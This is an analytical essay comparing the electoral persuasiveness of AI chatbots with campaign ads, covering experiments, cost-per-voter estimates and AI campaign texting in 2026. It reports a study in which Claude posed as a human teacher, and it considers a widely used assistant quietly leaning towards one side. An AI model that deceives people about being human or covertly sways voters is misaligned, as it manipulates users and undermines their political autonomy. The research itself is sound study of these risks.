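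If a third of the measured shift came from participants telling researchers what they want to hear, most of the gap with field experiments would remain. Velez and colleagues' 21-point shift on a hypothetical ballot measure would become 14 points, still more than four times the 3.23-point average in field experiments on real ballot measures. In the American presidential race, this tendency could account for the whole 1.4-point shift, but the chatbots' effect there was already close to that of campaign contact.

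Adding de Quidt and colleagues' cues to a chatbot study would give a better estimate. Researchers would randomly assign people to a persuasive or a placebo conversation. Just before the final question, they would tell some people in each group that they expected high ratings, tell others that they expected low ones, and tell the rest nothing. The smallest plausible effect is the difference between people who had the persuasive conversation and were nudged against the chatbot's side, and people who had the placebo conversation and were nudged towards it. This need not be expensive, because de Quidt and colleagues got similar limits by having the same people repeat a task with a cue added the second time.

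The cues might still be weaker than the pressure of a ten-minute conversation, so the study should also disguise a follow-up survey, as Kalla and Broockman did with their doorstep experiments. A week after the chat, half the participants would get the policy question from the same researchers, and half from an apparently unrelated pollster, among dozens of other questions. Forgetting would affect both halves equally, so if the chatbot's effect were much larger in the survey that openly came from the researchers, the difference would be a good measure of how much participants had been trying to please them.

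## Competing messages in the 2016 and 2020 presidential races

Survey experiments would differ from elections even if every participant answered honestly. Participants usually hear one side's message once, with no reply from the other side. Voters in an American presidential race have heard about the candidates for months, and each campaign disputes what the other tells them. Nickerson and Rogers argue that experiments that isolate single messages from this "chaotic din" probably overstate what campaigns achieve.

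The argument combines two ideas, saturation and cancellation. Saturation means voters late in a big race already know so much that one more message adds little. Cancellation means both sides' messages work but offset each other.

Cancellation between opposing messages explains less than it seems to, because an experiment can still measure the effect of one message when another offsets it. Suppose Baker's campaign sends every voter a leaflet that reduces Adams's support by two votes in every hundred. Adams's campaign then sends a randomly chosen half of the voters its own leaflet, which wins those two votes back. Adams's support ends where it began among voters who received both leaflets and two points lower among the rest, so the experiment correctly measures a two-point effect for Adams's leaflet.

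Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out can explain why an election result barely changes, but not why the 49 field experiments collected by Kalla and Broockman found an average effect close to zero. An opponent's message would reduce the effect of a candidate's leaflet in a randomised experiment only if it made the leaflet itself less persuasive, for instance by giving voters a reason to distrust it.

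### One more advertisement in 2016

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, measured the effect of one more message in the middle of a presidential race. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day in 2016, they randomly showed 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, supplied by the polling company YouGov, one or two current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidate on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. About 34,000 people took part in what amounted to 59 experiments.

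The researchers used data on campaign spending and news coverage to pick 49 advertisements. According to the paper's *Errata*, 24 of them attacked Donald Trump, 11 attacked Hillary Clinton, six promoted Clinton and three promoted Trump.

On average, an advertisement moved opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction (about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale). It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about two points.

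The chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested in the United States shifted people's stated votes two or three times as far as the advertisements that chatbot studies usually use as a benchmark. But the margins of error overlap, and a conversation takes much longer than an advertisement.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects that offset each other. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and advertisements from outside groups did no better than those from candidates. However, pro-Democratic advertisements moved Democrats' vote choice by 2.7 points (standard error 0.8), while pro-Republican ones did not win them over. Republicans showed no similar preference for their own side's advertisements.

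The weekly results differed by about as much as chance would produce. If journals had published only the statistically significant ones, readers would have seen four results, three of them showing that an advertisement had backfired.

The variation may still matter to a campaign. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on vote choice have a standard deviation of 2 points around the average of 0.7. If that is right, about 95% of advertisements have an effect between −3.3 and 4.7 points, and a campaign that could reliably pick the best ones would get several times the average effect. But the data don't quite rule out, at the usual 5% level, that every advertisement has the same effect (p = 0.07).

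### Did saturation make the advertisements weaker?

If saturation matters, advertisements should have less effect in battleground states, where people see far more of them. Coppock and colleagues report that the advertisements worked about as well there as elsewhere. The evidence supports this for opinions of the candidates (a difference of −0.008 points, with a standard error of 0.033) but is less clear for vote choice. The estimated effect on vote choice was 1.7 percentage points smaller in battleground states, with a standard error of 1.0. That difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the direction expected if saturation matters and is more than twice as large as the average effect.

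The evidence on timing is also mixed. The effect on vote choice fell by about 0.9 points with each month of the campaign in one version of the analysis and 0.8 in the other, and only the larger decline was statistically significant. A decline would fit Kalla and Broockman's finding that early contact works better. But seven of the advertisements ran in more than one week of the study and did about equally well each time. Opinions of the candidates also moved slightly more in the general election than in the primaries, though that difference could be due to chance.

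Comparing states also tests only one source of saturation, campaign advertising. Voters in California saw few campaign advertisements in 2016 but plenty of news coverage of Trump.

Races with less campaigning are a better test of whether saturation with campaign messages explains the weak effects. An article about campaign contact experiments on the political science site Good Authority reports minimal persuasion in uncompetitive races too, and concludes that saturation is not the whole explanation.

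### Why messages about Biden worked better than messages about Trump

Voters might also ignore a message because it comes from the opposing party. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tried to separate the effects of party loyalty and prior knowledge. They ran four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 race, using 291 messages for or against Trump and Joe Biden. If voters defend their party regardless of the information, messages about either candidate should fail, but if they weigh new information against what they already know, messages about the less familiar candidate should work better. Trump had dominated the news for four years as president, while many voters knew much less about Biden.

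A simple model shows why knowledge matters. Suppose a voter's opinion of a candidate is the average score, from 0 to 100, of everything they have heard about the candidate. The average is 40, and a new item scores 90.

- After 10 earlier items, the average rises to (10 × 40 + 90) / 11 ≈ 44.5.
- After 200 earlier items, it rises to (200 × 40 + 90) / 201 ≈ 40.2.

The same message moves the first voter 18 times as far as the second, although neither has any party loyalty. An item that scores 40 moves neither voter because it confirms what they already think. This may be why new facts about a candidate voters already know well often have little effect.

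The results fit the information account. In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (Grossmann, 2022), Kalla said that messages about Biden, whether positive or negative, moved the vote margin by about four points, while messages about Trump moved it by about one and a half.

Because a switched vote counts twice in the margin, these figures correspond to roughly 2 points of vote share for messages about Biden and 0.75 points for messages about Trump. The Trump figure is almost the same as Coppock and colleagues' average for 2016, when about half the advertisements attacked Trump. The Biden figure is about the same as the effect of a single chatbot conversation in 2024.

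Kalla warned against applying the effect sizes to real campaigns and gave more weight to the difference in effect between the two candidates. A general reluctance to listen, or a general wish to please researchers, would not produce that difference.

Specific messages also persuaded more than vague ones. The most persuasive pro-Biden message described his part in keeping Ebola out of the United States as vice-president and his proposals for dealing with the coronavirus. Other persuasive messages covered his record of passing laws with Republican votes and his childhood in Scranton, Pennsylvania. Republicans also moved towards Biden, and among them strong partisans moved about as much as weak ones.

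One election can't settle the question, because Trump and Biden differ in more than fame, as Kalla acknowledged. Broockman and Kalla therefore repeated the test in August 2024, when Harris was the newcomer. In *What's better than calling Trump weird?*, they report showing more than 100,000 people either one of 76 video advertisements or an unrelated one. Advertisements praising Harris won her votes. Those attacking Trump made a few of his supporters indifferent but won Harris no votes.

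This second test is weaker than the one in 2020 because none of the advertisements attacked Harris or praised Trump. The result could mean that messages about the less familiar candidate work better, or that praise works better than attacks. Broockman and Kalla also collected the data as advisers to Democratic consultants, though they published the result for each message.

Party loyalty may matter more in a bitter campaign than in a calm survey. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports an experiment in which partisans accepted both welcome and unwelcome information under neutral conditions. When the researchers made them feel adversarial, they dismissed the unwelcome information and ended up further apart after considering the same evidence. The last weeks before an election probably resemble the adversarial condition more than the neutral one, so a message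 could fail because of the hostile mood, even if voters had never heard it before.

### Hearing both sides

In experiments published in 2010, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing messages cancelled each other out when people received them at the same time. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Two campaigns with equal resources can therefore have unequal effects if one of them reaches voters last.

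*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. The messages were just as persuasive when participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite position. But learning a leader's position is weaker opposition than hearing the leader's arguments, and policy views change more easily than loyalty to a candidate.

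In a real campaign, a message's effect also depends on how long it lasts and whether repetition strengthens it. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on both questions, using partisan news. In November 2017, participants read an article on legalising marijuana, presented as coming from Fox News or MSNBC, or one about grocery shopping. The Fox article moved opinions by 0.13 standard deviations immediately and by an estimated 0.21 two weeks later. The MSNBC article had no detectable effect at any point. But participants had chosen another article to read in the second week, so the two-week result combines any lasting effect of the first article with any effect of the second.

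The other two experiments, in July 2021, avoided that problem by showing people news about breaking up large technology companies only once. The table shows the change in how many of nine companies participants wanted to break up, compared with people who saw something unrelated to politics.

| What participants saw | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles for breaking them up | +0.17 | +0.24 |
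| Fox articles against | −0.21 | about 0 |
| MSNBC video for breaking them up | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Fox video against | −0.31 | −0.11 |

Both MSNBC effects were still statistically significant after a week, but neither Fox effect was. None of the effects remained significant on a broader measure of opinions about technology companies. Only 38% of participants returned in the article experiment and 54% in the video experiment.

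Baum and colleagues chose issues on which politicians in both parties disagree among themselves, so these results probably overstate how long persuasion about a presidential candidate would last. They cite earlier research that found that the effects of campaign advertisements fade fairly quickly, and suggest that opinion changes fade faster when people keep seeing information that conflicts with the original message. Competing messages may therefore make an effect shorter as well as smaller.

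The marijuana experiment was also meant to test whether a second article adds to the effect of the first. Some participants read Fox articles in both weeks, and others read Fox one week and MSNBC the next. But each combination had at most 148 people, too few to tell. Baum and colleagues calculate that even the simplest version would need about 12,000 people if a second article had as much effect as the first, and conclude that such a study is impractical for most researchers.

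Chatbots might make the study practical. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, and the overt conversation that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, nearly three times as much as the Fox article. On the same assumptions, about 1,700 people would be enough. If a second conversation added only half as much as the first, the study would need about 6,600 people, still fewer than many chatbot experiments have recruited.

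### Testing the argument on chatbots

The chatbots had a smaller effect in the United States than in Canada and Poland, as saturation would predict, but the three experiments also differed in other ways.

If prior knowledge limits persuasion, arguments for a newcomer should work better than arguments for a familiar politician in the same country. When Canada voted in 2025, Mark Carney had been Liberal leader only since March, while Pierre Poilievre had led the Conservatives since 2022. Yet the pro-Carney chatbot was slightly less persuasive than the pro-Poilievre one. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot gained slightly more votes than the pro-Trump one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

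These comparisons are an imperfect test because participants rated one candidate against the other, so a chatbot could improve Poilievre's standing by telling people something new about Carney. Broockman and Kalla's finding that specific messages persuade better fits the chatbot results, since Lin and colleagues' chatbots also relied heavily on facts and reasoned argument. A chatbot might also overcome saturation by finding a fact that a particular voter has not heard. In the American race, though, a chatbot with access to the web moved people very little.

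The experiments provide less evidence on whether opposing messages cancel out, because each participant talked to only one side's chatbot. If the two effects add up, a Canadian who talked to both would finish about where they started. A study could test this by randomly assigning people to talk to one chatbot, the other, both or neither. If the Carney chatbot moved people as much after a conversation with the Poilievre chatbot as it did alone, competition would not change either chatbot's effect. If it moved them less, competition could also explain part of the gap between these experiments and field experiments.

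Even if conversations with opposing chatbots cancel each other out, voters may not have both. Someone who chooses to talk to a campaign's chatbot will probably pick the one for the candidate they already like. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, chatbots made supporters of the candidate they promoted slightly more likely to say they would vote. If both campaigns' chatbots did this equally well, the margin would stay the same but turnout would rise.

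### When competition offers less protection

Opposing campaigns' messages cancel out only if they reach similar numbers of people. Suppose a campaign's chatbot wins two votes for every hundred people it talks to. If Adams's chatbot talks to 30% of the electorate and Baker's talks to 10%, Adams gains 0.6 percentage points and loses 0.2, a net gain of 0.4. In a presidential race, Adams's extra conversations would still have a limited effect because voters already know a lot about the candidates, however little Baker's campaign can spend.

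Voters have less protection from persuasion in obscure contests. Few people know anything about the candidates for a state court, so the first detailed argument they hear can influence them strongly. The other side may also lack the money to respond, or may not notice that it needs to. In North Carolina in 2016, flyers moved support far more in the state Supreme Court race than in the race for governor.

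Persuasion is weak even in partisan races with little campaigning, which suggests that party labels make voters harder to persuade. Voters therefore seem easier to persuade in primaries, ballot measures and nonpartisan local elections than in an uncompetitive race for Congress.

A single AI assistant that most voters use and that leans slightly towards one side would differ most from an ordinary campaign. A campaign can see its opponent's advertisements and reply to them, but it can't see millions of private conversations. The assistant's effect on votes would also be hard to measure, because almost no voters would be unexposed and available as a comparison group. Most people already have firm views of presidential candidates, so the assistant would probably change few votes in that race. It could matter more in races lower down the ballot, where voters are likely to ask about candidates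 they know nothing about and may read only its answer.

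## What it costs to persuade a voter who must first be reached

In almost every chatbot experiment so far, researchers paid people to hold the conversation. A campaign would have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, and would pay to find them whether or not they changed their minds. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of winning a vote this way. They compared a chatbot with persuasive videos in two survey experiments, then advertised the chatbot on Meta's platforms to see who would use it.

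### A chatbot against a campaign video

The first experiment took place in December 2024 with 5,198 participants from Prolific. Some watched an unrelated video. Others watched a teacher explain for three minutes why undocumented students should pay the lower in-state rate at public colleges. The rest chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. Claude introduced itself as an AI in half of the chats and posed as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, in the other half, with no detectable difference between the two.

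The chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 steps on the five-step scale and the teacher by 0.349. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who answered again, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196, so a little over half of each effect had lasted.

Few campaigns can get people to watch a three-minute video. In their second experiment, in March 2025, Chen and colleagues compared advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds with a newer Claude model on three issues, with 5,267 participants. The advertisement did better on letting transgender people use the bathroom that matches the gender they live as (9.8 percentage points against 6.0). The chatbot did slightly better at arguing against a $15 minimum wage, and the two were about level on tuition. Across the three issues combined, the advertisements and the chatbot changed the share of supporters equally, though the advertisements did slightly better on the five-step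 scale.

Claude might have beaten the advertisements if it had been allowed to write longer replies. Its instructions capped each reply at 60 words, and in the median conversation it wrote 281 words in total. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI lost its lead over coached debaters when they limited its messages to about 60 words each.

### The price of one persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues' cost estimate comes down to a division:

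cost per persuaded voter = c / (e × d)

If c is the cost of approaching one person, e is the share of people approached who engage, and d is the effect on those who engage, then e × d is the intent-to-treat effect on everyone approached. Running the chatbot adds about five cents per conversation, so the total cost per persuaded voter is (c / e + $0.05) / d.

In February 2025 the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot.

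- Cost per account reached: $199.74 / 14,523 = $0.0138
- Share who engaged: 55 / 14,523 = 0.38%
- Cost per conversation: $0.0138 / 0.0038 ≈ $3.63, or $3.68 with running costs
- Cost per persuaded voter: $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

The effect that remained after five weeks was about 5 percentage points (0.05), so gaining one lasting supporter takes about 20 conversations. Chen and colleagues also tried two other ways of finding people and used the same 5-point effect for each.

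| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has a range of $48 to $75.

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a policy five weeks later and otherwise would not have, and nobody cast a vote. The 5-point effect is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe it as the effect on support for in-state tuition, but their appendix gives 6.9 points for that question, and 5 is closer to the average across the three immigration policies they asked about. Using 6.9 would lower the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $53. The margin of error matters more, since effects of 2 or 8 points would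 also fit the data and would put the cost at $184 or $46.

### Where the $100 comes from

To estimate the cost of persuading a voter by the usual methods, Chen and colleagues used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners told them that these cost about $50 per thousand views in 2024, or five cents a view. The researchers assumed that a video that moved opinion by 5 points in the survey would move it by only 0.05 points on YouTube, which gives a cost of $100 per voter persuaded ($0.05 / 0.0005).

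That hundredfold discount came from a poll of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, who estimated how much of a survey effect would survive in a real YouTube campaign. Their median estimate was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%. With the median, the cost of a vote won by advertising falls from $100 to about $7, a tenth of the chatbot's $74. Google's own price range of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views would lower the cost of advertising further.

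The researchers applied no discount to the chatbot. Some difference in treatment is fair, because a YouTube view may count even if the person wasn't watching, while a chatbot conversation counts only if the person typed something. But the researchers saw in the transcripts that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific participants did. If those conversations were half as persuasive, the price would be $147.

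Chen and colleagues call this a bounding exercise. They made assumptions that favour the chatbot on both sides of the comparison and still concluded that chatbots pose no substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods. With the experts' median estimate, ordinary advertising is cheaper than the chatbot, so the numbers don't show that AI has made votes cheaper. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, nonetheless cites them as a sign that persuasion is now, at least in theory, "dirt cheap".

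### If half as many people engage

If the unpaid Meta advertisement had drawn half as many people into a conversation, 0.19% instead of 0.38%, the advertising cost per conversation would have doubled to $7.26, and the cost per persuaded voter would have risen to about $146. A smaller drop, from 55 conversations to 40, would have made the chatbot cost as much per persuaded voter as the $100 advertisement. Chance alone could produce such a drop, since a count as small as 55 is compatible with a true cost per persuaded voter anywhere from about $57 to $97.

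The cost of persuading a voter through the paid advertisement depends on where people drop out. Of the 248 people who took that survey, 59% said nothing to the chatbot, and 168 gave an email address to collect their dollar. If half as many people had responded to the advertisement but the same share of them had talked, the cost would rise from $53 to about $72. If the same number had collected the dollar but half as many had talked, it would rise to about $105, because the campaign would be paying people who stayed silent.

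The cost per person is $53 if engaging means typing at least one message, and $73 if it means typing two or more, which only 73 people did.

Reaching voters is barely a problem on Prolific, because people there have signed up to do what researchers ask. This makes Prolific the cheapest of the three, but it also means Prolific could never supply many votes.

### Why a low price can buy few votes

At $50 a vote, a campaign with $10 million could in theory win 200,000 votes. If it recruited through Prolific, though, it would run out of people first, because the platform has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost about $263,000 and win 5,500 votes nationwide, including 165 in a state with 3% of the users.

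Meta has a far larger audience, but few of its users respond. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and 57,000 votes, or about four votes for every 10,000 adults reached. At the rates they observed, this would cost about $4.2 million. They say 57,000 may be an upper bound because a university ran the advertisements, and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

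Spending more on advertising does not remove the limit on how many voters a campaign can get to talk to a chatbot. The people who respond to the first advertisement are the most willing to discuss politics with one, and showing it again mostly reaches those who have already ignored it. Offering $1 roughly tripled the share of people who typed at least one reply, from 0.38% to 1.24%, but the campaign would be paying more to reach people who care less and may not listen for long.

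Chen and colleagues say that traditional methods are much easier to scale, but their own figures make this less clear. They estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, which is fewer than the chatbot's 57,000 and almost the same number per person reached. Advertising has the advantage only if the advertisements' effect is discounted less. At the experts' median of 14%, the same month would win about 294,000 votes. Advertising's advantages in scale and price therefore both depend on the same guess by 12 people.

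### Newer models against the same kind of advertisement

In March 2026 the same group reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) that chatbots had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. The first of their two experiments, in August 2025, covered in-state tuition and the minimum wage. The table compares its results with those from March 2025, in percentage points of support gained immediately after the conversation or video.

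| Issue and date | Chatbots | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition, March 2025 | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| For in-state tuition, August 2025 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage, March 2025 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage, August 2025 | 13.6 | 5.9 |

All four models tested in August were more persuasive than the advertisement on both issues. But the chatbots' average effect hardly changed between the two studies, while the advertisements' effect fell. The comparison on tuition is still sound, because the researchers randomly assigned people in one sample to the video or to a chatbot. Perhaps opinion on immigration had become harder to change by August, and the newer chatbots overcame this while the video did not.

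The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable. A technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the 9.7-point estimate from their March experiment and reweighted it to match the August participants, which lowered it to 5.9 points.

Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the chatbots' lead to better models, but the instructions had also changed. The new ones either asked the model to persuade, with no advice on how, or told it to rely on information. The chatbot's median output per conversation also rose to 614 words, more than twice the March figure. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI became less persuasive when they limited its length, so the extra words may have contributed as much as the newer models.

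The second experiment, in November 2025, had no advertisement. Its 6,157 participants either talked to a chatbot that argued against their view or were in a placebo group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The margins of error overlap, but Claude also came first and Grok last in August, apart from one close result on the minimum wage.

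Telling the chatbots to use facts and evidence did not make them more persuasive overall, contrary to what Hackenburg's group and Lin and colleagues had found. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and opinions changed most in conversations with such suggestions. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

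The benchmark therefore revises the finding that chatbots and advertisements persuade about equally well. It doesn't change the cost of finding people, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. If the chatbots' advantage of about 50% on tuition also held after five weeks, the price on Meta would fall from $74 to about $49, and the 57,000 votes would become about 86,000, or 0.07% of the adults reached.

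### Whether people want to talk to an AI campaigner

People might avoid a campaign's chatbot because it is a machine, or because they don't want a political conversation with anyone. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tried to separate these reasons. In February and March 2026, they asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them, then imagine that a campaign on the other side of the issue had contacted them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact was a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it offered information or openly tried to change the person's mind.

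Willingness to take part averaged 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, slightly below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (not at all interested) to 7 (very interested). Replacing the human with an AI raised the average by 0.02 in the United States and lowered it by 0.03 in Britain, with margins of error of about 0.2. This suggests that e in the cost formula need not be lower for a chatbot than for a person, at least when the campaign disagrees with the voter.

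Participants in both countries found AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach, by more than half a point on the seven-point scale. AI outreach also made them more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and think worse of the organisation behind it.

The cost formula leaves out any votes lost among people who see an advertisement but don't start a conversation, and this could matter because so few people respond. The 55 conversations from Chen and colleagues' unpaid advertisement would have won between two and three votes. Another 14,468 accounts saw the advertisement and did not start a conversation. If it put off one in 5,000 of those people enough to change their vote, the campaign would gain nothing. But most people who scroll past an advertisement probably forget it at once, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants had to spend at least ten seconds on a description that,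 in the persuasive version, mentioned "persuasion techniques". Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also did not ask participants how they would vote.

Stated interest is also a poor guide to behaviour. Participants in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study reported moderate interest, averaging 3.6 out of 7, but fewer than four in a thousand of the accounts that Chen and colleagues reached typed a word to the chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recruited their participants from Prolific, so these were people who already answered questions for money. Response rates from actual campaigns are better evidence.

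A chatbot might, however, reach a few voters who would never open the door to a canvasser. In Britain, people who said they avoided political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to the AI than to a human campaigner. The same pattern appeared in the United States but was not quite statistically significant.

### Reach against persuasiveness

According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, researchers have focused on how persuasive a message is, although the number of people it reaches varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as the average one. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

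In the *Science* study by Hackenburg's group, the most heavily optimised chatbot conversations moved opinions 1.7 times as far as the average one, while YouTube advertising's monthly audience is about 380 times the size of Prolific's American membership. Simon similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one.

The argument is weaker when it compares different kinds of contact. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot conversation has an effect of 5 points and a YouTube view 0.05, a hundredfold difference. This is why their chatbot could match the advertisement's votes per person reached even though so few people talked to it. The experts' median estimate gives a ratio of only about seven, but that is still larger than the difference between a good advertisement and an average one.

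Messages that reach more people may also persuade each of them less. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, found that online video ads with more views were less successful at making people want to buy the product. That evidence is old and concerns shopping, and a message's effect per person would have to fall by 99% to cancel out an audience a hundred times larger.

The best reply is that the essay compares all digital content, most of which hardly anybody sees, while in a close, well-funded race Adams and Baker can both pay to reach much the same voters. Neither can gain a hundredfold advantage in audience. If each holds 100,000 conversations, and Adams's chatbot wins five votes per hundred while Baker's wins three, Adams comes out 2,000 votes ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues studied contests of this kind and found that an AI beat even professional persuaders.

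That reply depends partly on the AI's advantage lasting. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen to 1.5 points, so exposure still matters a lot. They conclude that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, and they acknowledge that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce without paying people.

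Single-message experiments are also least informative about repeated exposure. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one campaign advertisement is a tiny share of the political communication a person meets in a lifetime, so each advertisement can have a small effect even if all of them together have a large one. In their experiment with social media creators, Chmel and colleagues found signs that creators can persuade through either trust or volume. Creators who rarely discussed politics earned more trust and persuaded more per video, while mainly political creators made up for lower trust with more political content. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that a trusted source can achieve with a few messages what a less trusted one needs many to do.

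## AI campaign texts and voters' own questions in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterms, so estimates of how many people will talk to one no longer depend on data from a $200 research advertisement. Many more voters asked ChatGPT, Claude or another assistant about the election on their own. There are now figures for both kinds of conversation, but some come from companies that sell AI texting, and none measure how people voted.

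### How AI texting works

A campaign gives a vendor its candidate's biography, policies and events, and the vendor trains a chatbot on them. A person still almost always writes and sends the first text, according to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist interviewed for NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. The chatbot takes over when someone replies.

Convos, a startup that sells AI texting to campaigns, tells them to introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, this is meant to replace the usual block of text and link with a conversation about whatever the voter wants to know. Tom Carroll, the company's chief executive, told NPR that the chatbot answers within 30 seconds in any language.

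The chatbots also record what voters care about, and campaigns use that to shape later messages. Some campaigns may use the chatbots mainly for this. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI", but he used AI texts as another way to make people feel that the campaign was listening.

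These chatbots probably have fewer facts and arguments to draw on than the ones in the experiments. Carroll said that the Convos chatbot in Wisconsin used only its client's material, and CBS News describes campaign chatbots generally as language models loaded with approved content. Lin and colleagues' chatbots could search the web, and they were much less persuasive when they didn't use facts and reasoned argument.

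North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and New Jersey may soon adopt its own disclosure rule. Vendors told NPR that their clients prefer not to publicise the technology, partly because they don't know how voters will react. The public response rates therefore come from the few people willing to share them, and may be higher than average.

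### How many people replied

Before Wisconsin elected Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, to its Supreme Court in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message offered a virtual assistant that would answer questions about Taylor's record at any time before polling day. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded.

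The table sets this beside the other public figures. Vector Political is another company that sells AI texting.

| Who sent the texts | Reported response | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Over 10,000 of 1.1 million people (about 0.9%) | The sender |
| Vector Political, typical rates | 5–10% reply, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts | The seller |
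| Vector Political, 2026 up to the summer | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts (about 1%) | The seller |
| One midterm campaign | 1.7% of targeted voters | The campaign |

Vector's two sets of figures look inconsistent, since a 5–10% reply rate on 2.5 million texts would mean at least 125,000 replies. Many voters may have received several texts, or the company may count only longer exchanges as conversations. If 10–20% of those who reply go on to ten texts, 2.5 million messages would produce 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges, which fits the second explanation.

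The 1.7% figure comes from Tadepalli, who credits CBS News and adds that 10–20% of those people stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour by text message may include a lot of waiting and far less than the 14 minutes of continuous reading that made Hackenburg and colleagues' AI so persuasive.

If the same 10–20% applied in Wisconsin, between 1,000 and 2,000 of the 1.1 million people, or about 0.1–0.2%, would have had a long conversation. Chen and colleagues' unpaid Meta advertisement drew at least one typed message from 0.38% of accounts, a larger share, although the share of people who replied at all was higher in Wisconsin.

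The reply count may also include people asking the sender to stop, so not every reply starts a conversation. A Cleveland voter who got up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democratic campaigns with data and digital marketing, said in the same report that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. She doubted that the best use of AI was to rescue a channel people already hate.

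### What the Wisconsin texts could have won

A generous estimate treats all 10,000 replies as full conversations of the kind Lin and colleagues tested. In their experiments, stated votes differed by 2 to 3 percentage points between the American groups and by as much as 10 in Canada and Poland. Using 3 and 10 points:

- 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 votes
- 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 votes

If all of these voters would otherwise have chosen Taylor's opponent, the margin would change by twice as much, or 600 to 2,000 votes.

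Wisconsin Public Radio called the race lopsided. For comparison, the winner of the 2025 race for a seat on the same court led by 238,807 votes out of about 2.4 million, according to vote counts in Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin Supreme Court*. Two thousand votes is less than 1% of that lead. Even if every person who replied had switched sides, the margin would have changed by about 20,000 votes, still less than a tenth of the 2025 lead.

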